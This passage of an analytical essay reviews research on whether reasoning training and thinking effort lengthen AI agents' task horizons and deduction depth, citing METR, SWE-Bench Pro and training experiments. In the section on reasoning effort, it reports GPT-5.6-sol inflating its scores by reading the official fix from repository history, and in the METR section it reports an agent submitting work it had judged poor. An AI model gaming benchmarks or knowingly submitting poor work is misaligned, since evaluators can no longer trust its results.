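*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) compared models with and without written reasoning on a task that is long but otherwise trivial. The prompt contains a dictionary of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn the model receives one or more of the words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. If "apple" is 12 and "chair" is −30, a first turn with both words should bring the total to −18. The model needs no outside knowledge, and it doesn't have to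 plan, because the words it receives determine which numbers to add.

If a model gets every step right with the same probability $p$, independently of the other steps, and never corrects a mistake, it can complete $H = \ln(s)/\ln(p)$ steps with probability $s$. At 99% accuracy per step, it has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps.

Real models did worse than this suggests. With one word per turn and no written reasoning, all but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being right after 15 turns. Within both the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, larger models stayed accurate for more turns, even though the task needs no extra knowledge. Combining several answers from one model didn't reproduce the gain from size. Sinha and colleagues had at most four sizes per family, too few to fit a scaling law,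 but their results give some support to the view that making models larger can by itself lengthen the tasks AI completes.

Accuracy per turn also fell as the task went on, so the assumption of a constant $p$ was wrong. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors. When the history had no errors, the largest models without reasoning training, such as DeepSeek-V3, were still nearly perfect at turn 100. These models made more new errors as the share of errors in the history rose, and greater size didn't prevent this. This is probably because pretraining teaches a model to continue a text in keeping with what came before, which makes another wrong sum the most likely continuation of a text full of them.

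Qwen3 models with thinking switched on didn't have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to produce correct answers rather than plausible continuations. Or the models may have started fresh each turn, since the software deletes their earlier thinking and their new thinking didn't refer to past answers.

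Some evidence supports the fresh-start explanation. When Sinha and colleagues removed earlier turns from the input of models that weren't thinking, those models' errors also led to fewer new ones. However, asking ordinary models to write a chain of thought didn't solve the problem, and asking them to check their answers only partly solved it. So training may have contributed something that prompting doesn't, but the experiment can't show how much.

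Both gains could have a common cause, and a good candidate is that the models became less likely to let earlier errors lead to new ones. One wrong inference can ruin the rest of a proof, and an agent may repeat a command that has just failed. METR saw such repetition far less often with o1 than with GPT-4. Sinha and colleagues also found that agents' errors led to further errors on more realistic tasks, including simulated online shopping.

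They then tested how many steps a model could complete in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without a chain of thought, DeepSeek-V3 failed within four steps, and none of the models without reasoning training got past six. R1, which shares V3's base model, completed over 100. Among the other reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120 steps, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176.

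Part of the large difference between V3 and R1 would have appeared without reinforcement learning, because R1 could write out its work while V3 had to answer immediately. Ordinary models also handled many more steps when a prompt told them to write out their work. The number of steps doesn't measure deduction depth either, since the single-turn task could in theory be done in parallel, as Sinha and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a hundred numbers can be added in pairs, then the resulting sums in pairs, and so on, which takes seven rounds instead of a hundred. V3's failure therefore shows what it had learned to do in one pass, not a hard limit on its depth.

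### Agents with thinking switched off

The most direct evidence on agents comes from Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* They ran the same models on the same tasks, with the same prompts and scaffolds, at settings from no thinking to high reasoning effort. Two of the four benchmarks, AIME 2026 and GPQA Diamond, require a single answer to each question. Each model attempted the 30 AIME problems ten times and the GPQA science questions four times. The other two benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and SWE-Bench Pro, test agents. Each model made one attempt at each of 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench and 44 code repairs from SWE-Bench Pro.

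For AIME and the two agent tests, the table gives the percentage solved with thinking off and at the highest effort tested. It uses a corrected version of SWE-Bench Pro because, for many of the original tasks, agents could find the official solution in the repository's history.

| | AIME 2026 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SWE-Bench Pro, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 25 → 97 | 39 → 71 | 41 → 57 |
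| GPT-5.6-terra | 7 → 97 | 61 → 74 | 52 → 61 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 55 → 100 | 66 → 82 | 43 → 59 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 80 → 97 | 75 → 75 | 50 → 50 |
| GLM-5.2 | 46 → 91 | 58 → 72 | 50 → 43 |
| Inkling | 26 → 94 | 43 → 37 | 43 → 55 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 65 → 95 | 65 → 70 | 57 → 73 |
| Average | 43 → 96 | 58 → 69 | 48 → 57 |

With only one run per task, a 10-point difference in a single row could easily be luck, so the averages are more reliable. Thinking added 52 points on AIME but only about 10 on each agent test. The 52 points understate the difference because the AIME scores are near their ceiling. In log-odds, the scale on which METR's curve is a straight line, thinking helped seven to ten times as much on AIME as on the agent tests.

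On METR's curve, with a steepness β of 0.6, a rise from 58% to 69% corresponds to roughly three quarters of a doubling in the task horizon. The tasks vary in difficulty, which hides part of the change, so the real figure might be closer to a whole doubling. By comparison, horizons doubled about six times between GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5.

AIME is only a proxy for deduction, but the pencil puzzles that Waugh tested also depend on thinking, since GPT-5.2 solved almost none of them without it. Cutting the thinking phase therefore severely damages deduction in a single answer and moderately damages agents. This counts against the idea that deeper deduction during thinking lets agents complete long tasks. It fits better with separate causes for the two gains, or with a common cause that helps deduction much more than it helps agents. Both inferences assume that the agents were not doing the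 same deduction outside the thinking phase.

### OpenAI's models and Anthropic's

Online commenters on METR's results have said that reasoning helps OpenAI's models on agentic software tasks, but not Anthropic's. The results from Sun and colleagues fit this surprisingly well. Thinking raised the scores of all three versions of GPT-5.6 on both agent tests, by 9 to 32 points, while Claude Sonnet 5 scored the same with thinking off as at the highest effort.

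But Claude probably kept reasoning when Sun and colleagues switched thinking off. It still solved 80% of the AIME problems, presumably by working through them in its visible answer. GPT-5.6-terra solved 7%, so it seems to have answered most of them with little or no working. Switching thinking off may therefore have removed most of terra's written reasoning but only moved Claude's into the visible answer. If so, the remark reflects where the two companies' models write their reasoning, and doesn't show that Claude can do without it.

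Claude also scored 57% on Terminal-Bench at low effort with thinking available, 18 points lower than with thinking off. Anthropic's effort setting affects how much an agent plans and how many tools it uses, as well as how long it thinks. Low effort may have made Claude less thorough in general, while turning thinking off apparently left the rest of its behaviour at the default. Thinking off therefore can't be treated as the lowest point on the effort scale.

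Results on other tests conflict. *OccuBench* (2026) tests agents on professional tasks in an environment that a language model simulates. GPT-5.2 rose from 54.7% with no reasoning to 82.2% at extra-high effort, while Claude Opus 4.6 rose only from 70.2% at low effort to 73.8% at maximum. These gains are weak evidence for the remark because Claude started from low effort and GPT-5.2 from none. On Deep Research Bench, which tests research on the web, Mühlbacher (2026) found that Claude gained consistently from more thinking, but OpenAI's and Google's models did not. The pattern on software tasks is therefore not a general difference between the companies.

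### Does more effort help?

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents on nine benchmarks of coding, web browsing, science and customer service, with four of the models run at two levels of reasoning. Their abstract mentions "higher reasoning effort reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", and Sun and colleagues repeat the finding in similar terms. The detailed results support a weaker claim, that more reasoning gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. Some of those 21 may be ties.

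Even if all 21 were losses, they could easily be due to chance. If reasoning made no difference and each combination were a coin toss, reasoning would lose at least 21 of the 36 about one time in five. The result is reasonable evidence that extra reasoning didn't help agents much in these tests, but hardly any evidence that it hurt them.

The extra reasoning was also modest. For the three Claude models, Kapoor and colleagues compared no thinking with a "high" setting of 4,096 tokens. For the fourth model, o4-mini, they compared low effort with high effort, so thinking was on in both cases. Sun and colleagues allowed up to 128,000 tokens for a single AIME answer. A small token budget might be enough to choose the next command but not to work out why a large program fails.

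Much of GPT-5.6-sol's improvement at higher effort on the original SWE-Bench Pro probably came from better searching for the answer rather than better engineering. When Sun and colleagues ran the benchmark, the model's score rose from 61% at low effort to 77% at extra-high effort, but the share of tasks on which it read the official fix in the repository's history also rose, from 16% to 75%. In their corrected version, which removed that history and restricted internet access, it scored 59% at both effort levels.

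An agent can also fail tasks at higher effort that it solved at lower effort. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6-sol solved five new tasks when its effort went from high to extra-high, but it failed eight that it had solved before. The extra thinking may not have caused those failures, because in a follow-up on another benchmark, with four runs per task, such reversals were about as common as chance would produce.

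The strongest evidence that more reasoning effort helps comes from *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (Mehta, 2026). Mehta had coding agents build the same web application, a shared board where a team can post and discuss cards, 90 times. A human evaluator checked each version against 14 requirements. With Claude Opus 4.7, 5 of 18 versions met all the requirements on the first try at high effort, and 16 of 18 did at extra-high effort. Giving some of the agents a tool for testing the application in a browser raised the median cost by 42% to 68% but did not make the results more reliable.

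This difference is large, but it comes from a single task, and Mehta did not assign the settings at random. It also disappeared when the instructions included a paragraph asking for a polished design. In those runs, only 1 of 6 versions was perfect at each level of effort. Including them, 6 of 24 versions were perfect at high effort and 17 of 24 at extra-high.

It isn't clear that longer thinking produced the gain, either. Without the browser tool or a design prompt, agents wrote about as many tokens at extra-high effort as at high effort (medians of 45,000 and 46,000), yet all six versions were perfect at extra-high effort, compared with two of six at high effort. The setting seems to have changed how the model used its tokens. Most of the faults it prevented were in installing packages and getting the application to run in a container, which looks more like carelessness than a failure of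 long deduction. Since thinking was on at both levels, the comparison doesn't show what an agent can do without thinking.

Two smaller tests found little effect on quality. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports identical scores for Claude Opus 5 at all five effort levels on two programming tasks, but the model already had full marks at the default level, so more effort couldn't have raised its scores. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) tested two agents that build statistical models. More effort clearly increased their token use but improved their results on only some measures.

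### What the switch leaves in place

Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights, and switching thinking off leaves those weights unchanged. If training taught an agent to read error messages carefully or to give up on a command that has failed twice, the agent can still do so with thinking off. Switching thinking off may therefore lower performance by much less than training raised it.

AIME scores can stay high with thinking turned off. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 80% of the 2026 problems this way. R1-Zero scored about the same on the 2024 exam after reinforcement learning, while its base model scored under 16%. The exams and models differ, but Claude with thinking off is clearly not equivalent to a model that never had reasoning training.

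Turning thinking off can also make training look more important than it was. GPT-5.6-terra scores 7% with thinking off, which is lower than the DeepSeek base model from 2024, though terra is much newer and reaches 97% with thinking on. Weaker knowledge of maths is unlikely to explain the gap. Terra's training probably taught it to do its working in a separate phase, and it doesn't move that working into the answer when the phase is missing. An older model that never had such a phase would have written out its solution in the answer. The same problem affects the Redwood horizons. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that forcing a reasoning model to answer at once puts it in an unfamiliar situation and may lower its score, which would make recent progress without a chain of thought look slower than it is.

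A further problem with agents is that they keep writing after the chain of thought is cut. The scaffold that Sun and colleagues used for most of the models on SWE-Bench Pro requires one block of commands in each reply, but it lets the agent explain its plan before or after that block. Even an agent that may write only commands can reason through them. For example, an agent looking for the cause of a crash might run a command that prints the settings, see that one of them is empty, and search for the program that should have filled it. Each result is added to the text the model reads before its next command, just as writing "Nora is a fep" let a model use that conclusion in its next inference. The agent can also store a conclusion in a script, as a variable name or a comment.

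Agents also seem to compensate by taking more steps. On tasks that GPT-5.6-luna solved at every setting, the agent averaged 21.5 model calls with thinking off and 5.4 at low effort. The extra calls made the run with thinking off about 4.6 times as expensive. With thinking off, Claude Opus 4.6 likewise did far better on Waugh's puzzles when it could make one move at a time.

The modest loss on Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro is therefore the effect of removing the separate thinking phase while keeping the reasoning in notes, commands and their results. Agents would presumably do much worse without those too, but this can't be fully tested, because forbidding notes and comments would still leave the commands, and agents can't do the task without commands. Removing the effects of reasoning training as well would require a version of the same model with the same tool practice but no reasoning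 training, run in the same scaffold.

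## Does reinforcement learning on deduction carry over to agent tasks?

Training experiments come closest to that missing comparison, because researchers choose what a model learns and test it before and after training. Several such experiments have tested deduction, and they are stronger causal evidence than any comparison of released models. There is much less evidence of this kind for agent tasks.

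### Training a small model to a chosen depth

Wang and colleagues used their invented-word puzzles to train a model as well as to test existing ones. They started from Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, with its thinking mode off. To train it for depth 8, for example, they generated puzzles of every depth from 1 to 8. For each update, the model wrote eight answers to each of 256 puzzles. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it named the right conclusion in the required format and 0 otherwise. The update then favored the better answers in each group of eight, much as in R1-Zero's training. After every update, they tested the model on 1,000 new puzzles of the same kind and noted when it reached 90% accuracy. They started again from the original model for the next depth.

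The number of updates needed, $T$, grew with depth $D$ as a power law:

$$T \propto D^{\gamma}$$

The exponent γ depended on the logic. The table gives γ for all five settings, each of which adds to the one above it. The last column is the average gain, in percentage points, on eight math and science benchmarks not used in training.

| Logic | γ | Cost of doubling depth | Greatest depth trained | Gain on other benchmarks at that depth |
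|---|---|---|---|---|
| If-then rules only | 1.05 | 2.1× | 96 | 2.3 |
| with "and" | 1.67 | 3.2× | 28 | 2.6 |
| with "not" | 1.77 | 3.4× | 28 | 3.7 |
| with "or" | 2.11 | 4.3× | 20 | 6.8 |
| with "for all" | 2.60 | 6.1× | 14 | 10.7 |

With if-then rules only, doubling the depth from 48 to 96 doubled the updates the model needed, from 40 to 80. In the richest logic, it needed 98 updates for depth 8 and 414 for depth 14, the deepest run. Doubling the depth in that logic multiplies the updates by $2^{2.6}$, or about 6, so depth 16 should take roughly 590. Deeper puzzles also have longer prompts and lead to longer answers, so computation rises faster than the number of updates. Measured in computation, γ in the richest logic is 3.12, so doubling the depth takes almost nine times as much.

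A power law is fairly good news for anyone who wants deeper deduction. If the training computation had grown exponentially with depth, each extra step would have multiplied it by the same factor, and training would soon have become impractical. Wang and colleagues tried exponential curves, which fitted worse in all five logics. With an exponent of 3.12, ten times as much training computation roughly doubles the depth. OpenAI gave o3 about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, but nobody knows whether the exponent found for a small model on puzzles applies at that scale. The exponent was slightly lower for an 8-billion-parameter model.

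Models trained to depths 12 and 14 did progressively worse on deeper puzzles and fell to chance at about three times their training depth. At depth 28, twice its training depth, the model trained to depth 14 still scored 40%, the same as Qwen3.5-397B, which is about a hundred times its size. Lucky guesses may account for much of that score, so this is a modest success.

He and colleagues got a similar result with a 7-billion-parameter model. After 400 updates on LogicTree problems, its average accuracy rose from 13% to 60%. Part of that gain has little to do with depth, since accuracy on one-step problems rose from 36% to 90%. But the trained model's accuracy also fell less as the chains got longer. At depth 5 it kept 74% of its one-step accuracy, while the untrained model kept 22%. Besides rewarding answers, He and colleagues added a bonus when the chain of thought made the correct answer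 more probable, and they gave less weight to answers of unusual length, so their result is less direct evidence about outcome-based training.

### What the training changed besides depth

Qwen3-4B gained 10.7 points on other benchmarks after training on puzzles about invented predicates, which shows that the training improved more than its puzzle-solving. The gain was largest in competition mathematics, where its score rose from 21.7% to 43.8% on AIME 2024 and from 65.0% to 80.6% on AMC 2023, an easier competition. It gained 5.6 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. An 8-billion-parameter model gained 9.6 points on average.

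To test whether rewarding correct answers caused the gains, Wang and colleagues repeated the depth-8 run in the richest logic with different rewards. The average score on the eight benchmarks rose by 6.3 points when correct answers were rewarded, stayed the same when any answer in the right format was rewarded, and fell by 1.3 points when rewards were random. Answers grew from about 1,700 tokens to 5,600 when the reward depended on correctness and got shorter under the other two rewards. This is strong evidence that rewarding correct answers makes a model reason at greater length and more accurately.

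Training the model to imitate correct proofs instead taught it the puzzles better than reinforcement learning did (97% against 90%), but its average on the other benchmarks fell from 49.4% to 24.1%. I think this supports a narrower conclusion than a general advantage for reinforcement learning over supervised training.

The supplied proofs were terse, and the imitating model's answers contained only about 7 asserted steps each, compared with about 50 for the reinforcement-learned model. The imitating model scored about 9% on GPQA Diamond, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. The experiment shows that imitating short proofs badly damages a model's performance on other tasks, but it did not test imitation of long chains of thought.

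The same Qwen3-4B weights can reason at length when thinking is switched on, so the training may have partly revived behavior the model had already learned. A model with no earlier reasoning training might have improved less or more slowly.

The table also shows that following a long chain of simple steps was not the main thing that helped with mathematics. The model trained to depth 96 on if-then rules, the simplest logic, gained only 2.3 points elsewhere, while the one trained to depth 8 in the richest logic gained 6.3 after a similar number of updates (98 against 80). The two depths are not comparable, because each step in the richest logic may join several premises or rule out alternatives. Within that logic, greater training depth did bring larger gains.

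One problem that Wang and colleagues print asks for how many whole numbers $k$ between −500 and 500 the equation $\log(kx) = 2\log(x+2)$ has exactly one real solution. In all eight attempts, the untrained model reduced the equation to a quadratic, looked only for values of $k$ at which the two roots coincide, and got the wrong answer. The trained model also considered cases with two roots of which only one is allowed, since a logarithm needs a positive argument, and got the correct answer, 501, in seven of eight attempts. This is a single, hand-picked example, but it suggests that the model may have learned to check for overlooked cases, which would be useful to an engineer as well.

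### Chains of ordinary problems

Two studies from 2025 made long problems by joining short ones. In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) used school arithmetic problems from GSM8K. In their example, Weng babysits for 50 minutes at $12 an hour and earns $10. Betty's wallet costs ten times that, and the problem asks how much more money she needs to buy it. The answer, $5, becomes the number of pages in a letter that James writes to two friends twice a week, and the model must work out how many pages he writes in a year (1,040). The reward depends only on the final answer.

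Before training, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 82.8% of single problems. If mistakes were independent, it would have solved 0.828², or 69%, of the two-problem chains, but it solved 35%. The model was making mistakes beyond the arithmetic in each problem, such as losing track of an earlier answer. The altered numbers may also explain some of the shortfall, because they can make the later problem harder than the original.

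Motwani and colleagues then trained the model on single problems, then on pairs, and so on up to chains of five. Its accuracy on single problems rose only from 82.8% to 86.0%, while its accuracy on pairs rose from 35% to 59% and on chains of five from 3.6% to 9.8%. If mistakes were independent, accuracy on pairs would be the square of accuracy on single problems. The model achieved 51% of that predicted accuracy before training and 79% after it, so nearly all of the improvement was in carrying results forward from one problem to the next. Training on single problems alone left accuracy on pairs at 37% to 39%.

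The order of training matters because a model learns nothing from a problem when all its answers fail, which is also why R1-Zero needed a base model that sometimes succeeds. Suppose the model writes 16 answers to each chain of five and every chain is equally hard. At a success rate of 3.6%, all 16 answers would fail on 56% of the chains. After training on chains of up to four, the success rate on chains of five was 9.2%, which would reduce that share to about 21%.

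The gains on other tests were uneven. Accuracy on a set of propositional logic problems rose from 22.9% to 47.1%, while training on single arithmetic problems had lowered it to 12.4%. The AIME 2024 score doubled from 5.1% to 10.5%, but the exam has only 30 problems, so this means solving about three instead of one and a half. The score rose from 16.0% to 18.7% on a test of tracing links through long lists of random strings, which needs no mathematics, and fell slightly on geometry.

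*R-Horizon* (2025) chained harder problems and started from a model that already reasoned at length, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on answers written by R1. An answer counted as correct only if it solved every problem in the chain. The table shows the percentage solved after training on problems one at a time, in pairs or in fours.

| | AIME 2024, single | AIME 2024, pairs | MATH-500, single | MATH-500, chains of eight |
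|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.3 | 16.4 | 93.6 | 11.8 |
| Trained on single problems | 57.9 | 16.7 | 95.6 | 8.4 |
| Trained on pairs | 65.4 | 34.1 | 95.4 | 21.4 |
| Trained on chains of four | 62.9 | 34.8 | 94.6 | 50.6 |

Training on single problems raised the AIME score by almost ten points but did not improve accuracy on pairs of problems, and it may have reduced accuracy on chains of eight. The model solved 95.6% of single problems, so it should have solved about 70% of chains of eight if its mistakes were independent, but it solved 8%. Training on chains of four closed most of that gap.

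This casts doubt on the claim that reasoning training made deduction deeper, because R1-Zero, according to its public description, was trained on separate questions. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 87.3% on single AIME 2025 problems to 24.6% on chains of five, about half of what we would expect if its mistakes were independent. However, R1 held up far better than V3 as LogicTree problems got deeper, and a single hard competition problem can require a long chain of reasoning. R1-Zero was also trained for 10,400 updates, while Motwani and colleagues used 200 per stage. Enough ordinary reasoning training probably does deepen deduction, but less efficiently than training on chains of problems.

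Chained problems measure how a model divides its effort as well as how well it deduces. The 7-billion-parameter model in *R-Horizon* used too many tokens on the early problems, and models often stopped after answering only some of the questions. Training on chains led the model to spread its effort more evenly and to look back at earlier problems more often. An agent that works for hours needs those habits too. If they carry over to agent tasks, chained training might lengthen task horizons without making any single deduction deeper.

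### Distractions, and reasoning backwards

Real tasks also mix relevant facts with irrelevant ones. In *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of irrelevant information separately from depth. Their program generates stories in which people own, pass on and damage objects. Depth is the number of events that affect the object in question, and complexity depends on how many other people, objects and exchanges are in the story. They trained a tiny model of 107 million parameters from scratch on stories of depth 1 to 4 with few distractions. They had generated all of its training text, so they knew exactly what it contained. Then they applied reinforcement learning with 15 different selections of 220,000 problems each, and tested every version on 60 combinations of depth and complexity.

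Training selections that covered both depth and complexity worked better across the whole range than those that covered only one. For questions that follow events forward to find where an object ended up, extra depth in training helped more than extra distraction. On these questions, a good part of the gain carried over to combinations that the selection had left out.

The results were different for backward questions, in which the model sees how things stood before and after an event and has to work out what the event was. The model improved only on the combinations it had trained on, and on others it often did worse than before reinforcement learning. An engineer who starts from a crash and looks for the change that caused it is reasoning in this direction. If larger models have the same weakness, deeper forward deduction could help an agent follow a plan but do little for its debugging.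 A model this small is weak evidence about larger ones, although Zhu and colleagues found that existing large models were also weaker on the backward questions.

Results conflict on whether training should start with easy problems. Zhu and colleagues got better results by mixing all difficulties from the start. Wang and colleagues found that gradually raising the depth lowered the exponent in their richest logic from 2.60 to 2.30. When Motwani and colleagues mixed chains of all lengths, accuracy on pairs fell from 35% to 13%. The difference may depend on whether easy problems stay in training. Zhu and colleagues dropped them at each new stage, and the model lost some of what it had learned. Wang and colleagues kept shallow puzzles in the mix throughout, and in Motwani and colleagues' setup, a chain of four problems already contains shorter chains.

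### New ability or greater reliability?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model abilities it lacked or makes it use existing ones more consistently. They usually test this with a score called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model solves a given problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

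A problem that a model solves 2% of the time contributes 0.02 to pass@1 but 0.92 to pass@128. If training raises the success rate to 90%, the contribution to pass@1 rises to 0.90, while the contribution to pass@128 rises only to about 1. If the model had started with a one-in-a-million chance, 128 attempts would almost never have found the solution, and the same training would look like it had created a new ability.

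According to Motwani and colleagues, Yue and others (2025) found that models trained in the usual way outperform their base models when each gets one attempt (pass@1), but the base models catch up by about 128 attempts. This suggests that training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. *Learning to Use Tools* provides similar evidence from a model that practised arithmetic puzzles with a tool.

 

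*Learning to Use Tools* (2026) examines 16 answers to each problem. Training mainly increased the number of problems on which all or nearly all 16 were correct.

One reply is that the usual training stops too soon. The model's answers quickly become less varied, and if the set of training problems is fixed, progress then stalls. Motwani and colleagues kept adding longer chains of problems, which let them train for up to five times as many updates. On chains of six, seven and eight problems, longer than any in training, the resulting model stayed well ahead of the starting model even when both were allowed 128 attempts, while a model trained only on single problems did not.

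In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, scores on forward questions rose about as much at 128 attempts as at one. This is strong evidence that training widened the range of problems the model could solve, because an answer counted only if the written steps were also correct, which excludes lucky guesses. But most of the reward also depended on correct steps, so the model wasn't trained on outcomes alone. On analogy questions, the gain was mostly at one attempt.

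Wang and colleagues' detailed scores show both patterns. On AIME 2024, where guessing is useless, their best model solved 20 of the 30 problems at least once in eight attempts, up from 12. On GPQA Diamond, single-attempt accuracy rose by 5.6 points, but the share of questions solved at least once in eight attempts fell from 76% to 72%. Each question has four options, so a model whose answers vary will hit the right one by luck, and the fall may only mean the model's answers became more consistent. Eight attempts are also too few to tell whether the untrained model could have solved the other AIME problems with more tries.

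Both sides can be right, since the results depend on the training. Ordinary training on separate problems seems mostly to improve reliability, while training on progressively harder problems can enable the model to solve some it would otherwise almost never have solved.

### Why reliability alone could lengthen both measures

Neither deduction depth nor the task horizon gives credit for an answer that a model finds once in 128 attempts. Suppose a proof is a simple chain and the model gets each step wrong with a small probability $\varepsilon$. Suppose also that an agent makes $k$ decisions for each minute a person would need, and that each decision ruins the task with probability $\varepsilon'$. The depth and the horizon at 50% success are then approximately

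$$D_{50} = \frac{\ln 2}{\varepsilon}, \qquad h = \frac{\ln 2}{k\,\varepsilon'}$$

With two decisions per minute and a 1% chance of ruin at each, the horizon is about 35 minutes. Halving the chance of ruin doubles the horizon to 69 minutes, and halving $\varepsilon$ doubles the depth. If training makes a model more careful in general, both measures rise, even though the model has learned no new kind of inference and neither gain caused the other. This is the simplest common-cause account. It doesn't predict equal gains, because $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon'$ need not fall by the same factor.

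METR's results seem to count against reliability as the explanation, because an agent's repeated attempts at a task mostly all succeed or all fail, and random slips would produce more mixed results. But the pass@k dispute shows how it could still be right. An agent with a 5% chance of choosing the right approach will fail eight times in a row about two times in three, and so look incapable. If reinforcement learning makes that approach its usual choice, the agent will go from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding. It will choose the right approach more reliably, even if it slips just as often while carrying it out.

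### From deduction to tools

The decisive experiment would be to train a model only on logic or mathematics, without tools, and then test it on long tasks that require tools. None of the training experiments described here does this or measures a task horizon. Motwani and colleagues came closest in length, using documents and code repositories of up to two million words, but their model only had to answer questions about them. Its score on these questions rose from 35.0% to 37.9%.

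The closest study is *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?* (2025), in which researchers gave a model a code interpreter, trained it only on mathematics and tested it in other fields of reasoning. They conclude that its skill with the tool carried over to complex tasks in those fields. This shows that practice with a tool doesn't have to cover every subject in which the model will use it. But the model practised with the tool throughout training, and the researchers designed the tool's interface and the rewards to encourage transfer. The result therefore provides little evidence about how deduction training affects an agent, and it is consistent with the view that practice with tools is what matters.

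Some evidence also suggests that reasoning training can make agents worse. In *R-Horizon*'s multi-round web search tests, many of the reasoning models did poorly because they had lost the ability to call tools. Nobody tested the models without the reasoning training to confirm that it was the cause, but METR also saw o1-preview and o1 struggle with tools. In *Learning to Use Tools*, by contrast, the tool was available during training, and reinforcement learning raised the number of working tool calls per answer from less than one to about one. Whether a model uses tools readily may depend largely on whether its training included them.

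That makes the decisive experiment harder to interpret. A model trained on logic might fail at agent tasks because it had lost the ability to issue commands, even if it could now make deeper deductions. A fair test would give every version of the model the same small amount of practice with tools and vary only the training on deduction. The reverse experiment, training on agent tasks and testing on puzzles of fixed depth, would need a similar precaution, because a model trained to run code might do badly when it has to reason without it.

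The effect could also be too small to detect with METR's tasks. In the models that Sun and colleagues tested, switching thinking on raised the log-odds of success seven to ten times as much on AIME as on agent tasks. If deduction training carried over in the same proportion, the gain that Wang and colleagues achieved on AIME 2024 would lengthen a task horizon by only 13% to 19%, assuming a curve of typical steepness (β = 0.6). A 10-minute horizon would become 11 or 12 minutes, but the usual error in METR's estimates is a factor of two. The true effect might be several times larger, because switching thinking off leaves much of what a model learned in place. Even so, the experiment would need many more tasks than METR uses or a much bigger gain in deduction than anyone has produced in a small model.

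## Could better scaffolds explain the longer horizons?

A task horizon measures how a model performs together with its scaffold, the software built around it. Horizons could therefore have lengthened because engineers wrote better scaffolds, even if the models had hardly improved.

ReAct is a very simple scaffold. The model chooses an action, such as running a command. The scaffold carries it out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the model submits its work. Triframe, which METR built, adds deliberation before every action. One call to the model suggests a strategy, several parallel calls propose actions, and several more compare and rate the proposals. Triframe then runs only the highest-rated action. If a program crashes, a ReAct agent might reinstall a package straight away, while a Triframe agent would first compare that with reading the log or checking the settings.

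AI companies also have their own scaffolds for coding. OpenAI's Codex is a loop much like ReAct, with a better tool for editing files. Anthropic's Claude Code also runs a simple loop, but the model can start helper agents to search the code or plan the next steps. Both include long instructions for the model, including advice to keep a to-do list. Each company has tuned its scaffold to its own models.

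If better scaffolds drove the growth in horizons, moving a single model from an old scaffold to a new one should greatly lengthen its horizon. Horizons doubled about six times between GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5, so scaffolds responsible for half of those doublings would have to multiply a model's horizon by eight. Better scaffolds should not affect scores on deduction tests without tools, because a model that reads one puzzle and writes one answer has no action loop to improve. Yet on ZebraLogic's grids, those scores rose from 32% for GPT-4o to 81% for o1. Scaffolds therefore can't have caused both gains, but they could still have caused the longer horizons while reasoning training increased deduction depth.

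### METR's comparison

In February 2026 METR measured the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and compared them with its earlier measurements of Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. To judge whether the differences could be due to chance, it used the bootstrap, recalculating the horizons on many random resamples of its data. Opus 4.5 had a longer horizon in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which is practically a tie. GPT-5 had a longer horizon in Codex than in Triframe in 14.5%, so Triframe probably did somewhat better, though the difference was not statistically significant.

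A scaffold that multiplied the horizon by eight should have won nearly every sample, so an even split is evidence against an effect that large. It doesn't prove that the two scaffolds are equal, because a very noisy comparison would also split evenly.

Claude Code and Codex might have needed more tokens than METR allowed. The limit was 8 million for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5 in either scaffold. To check, METR plotted each agent's score against the number of tokens it used. For Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, the curve had not clearly levelled off at the limit. METR repeated the Opus 4.5 measurement in Claude Code with 32 million tokens, and in preliminary results the horizon barely changed.

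METR also inspected tasks on which the companies' scaffolds did much worse than its own, and corrected some scores where the automatic scorer had rejected right answers because of stray spaces or line breaks. If anything, that check should have favored Claude Code and Codex.

The comparison has several limitations. METR did not test GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 that may work much better in Codex, although the researcher who ran the tests doubts it would more than double the horizon. METR's adaptations of both scaffolds were still rough. People also mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively, whereas METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering further help, although there was no user. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code identified its solution as poor only at the last of four planned steps, and submitted it anyway.

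Triframe also makes the GPT-5 result harder to interpret. METR first developed it for o1-preview and thinks it suits reasoning models in general. Its procedure is more elaborate than that of Codex, even though Codex is a company's product, so the comparison did not test an advanced scaffold against a primitive one. The Opus 4.5 result is more informative because ReAct is about as basic as an agent scaffold can be. METR also tried Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in April 2025 and saw no major improvement.

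### Growth in nearly the same scaffold

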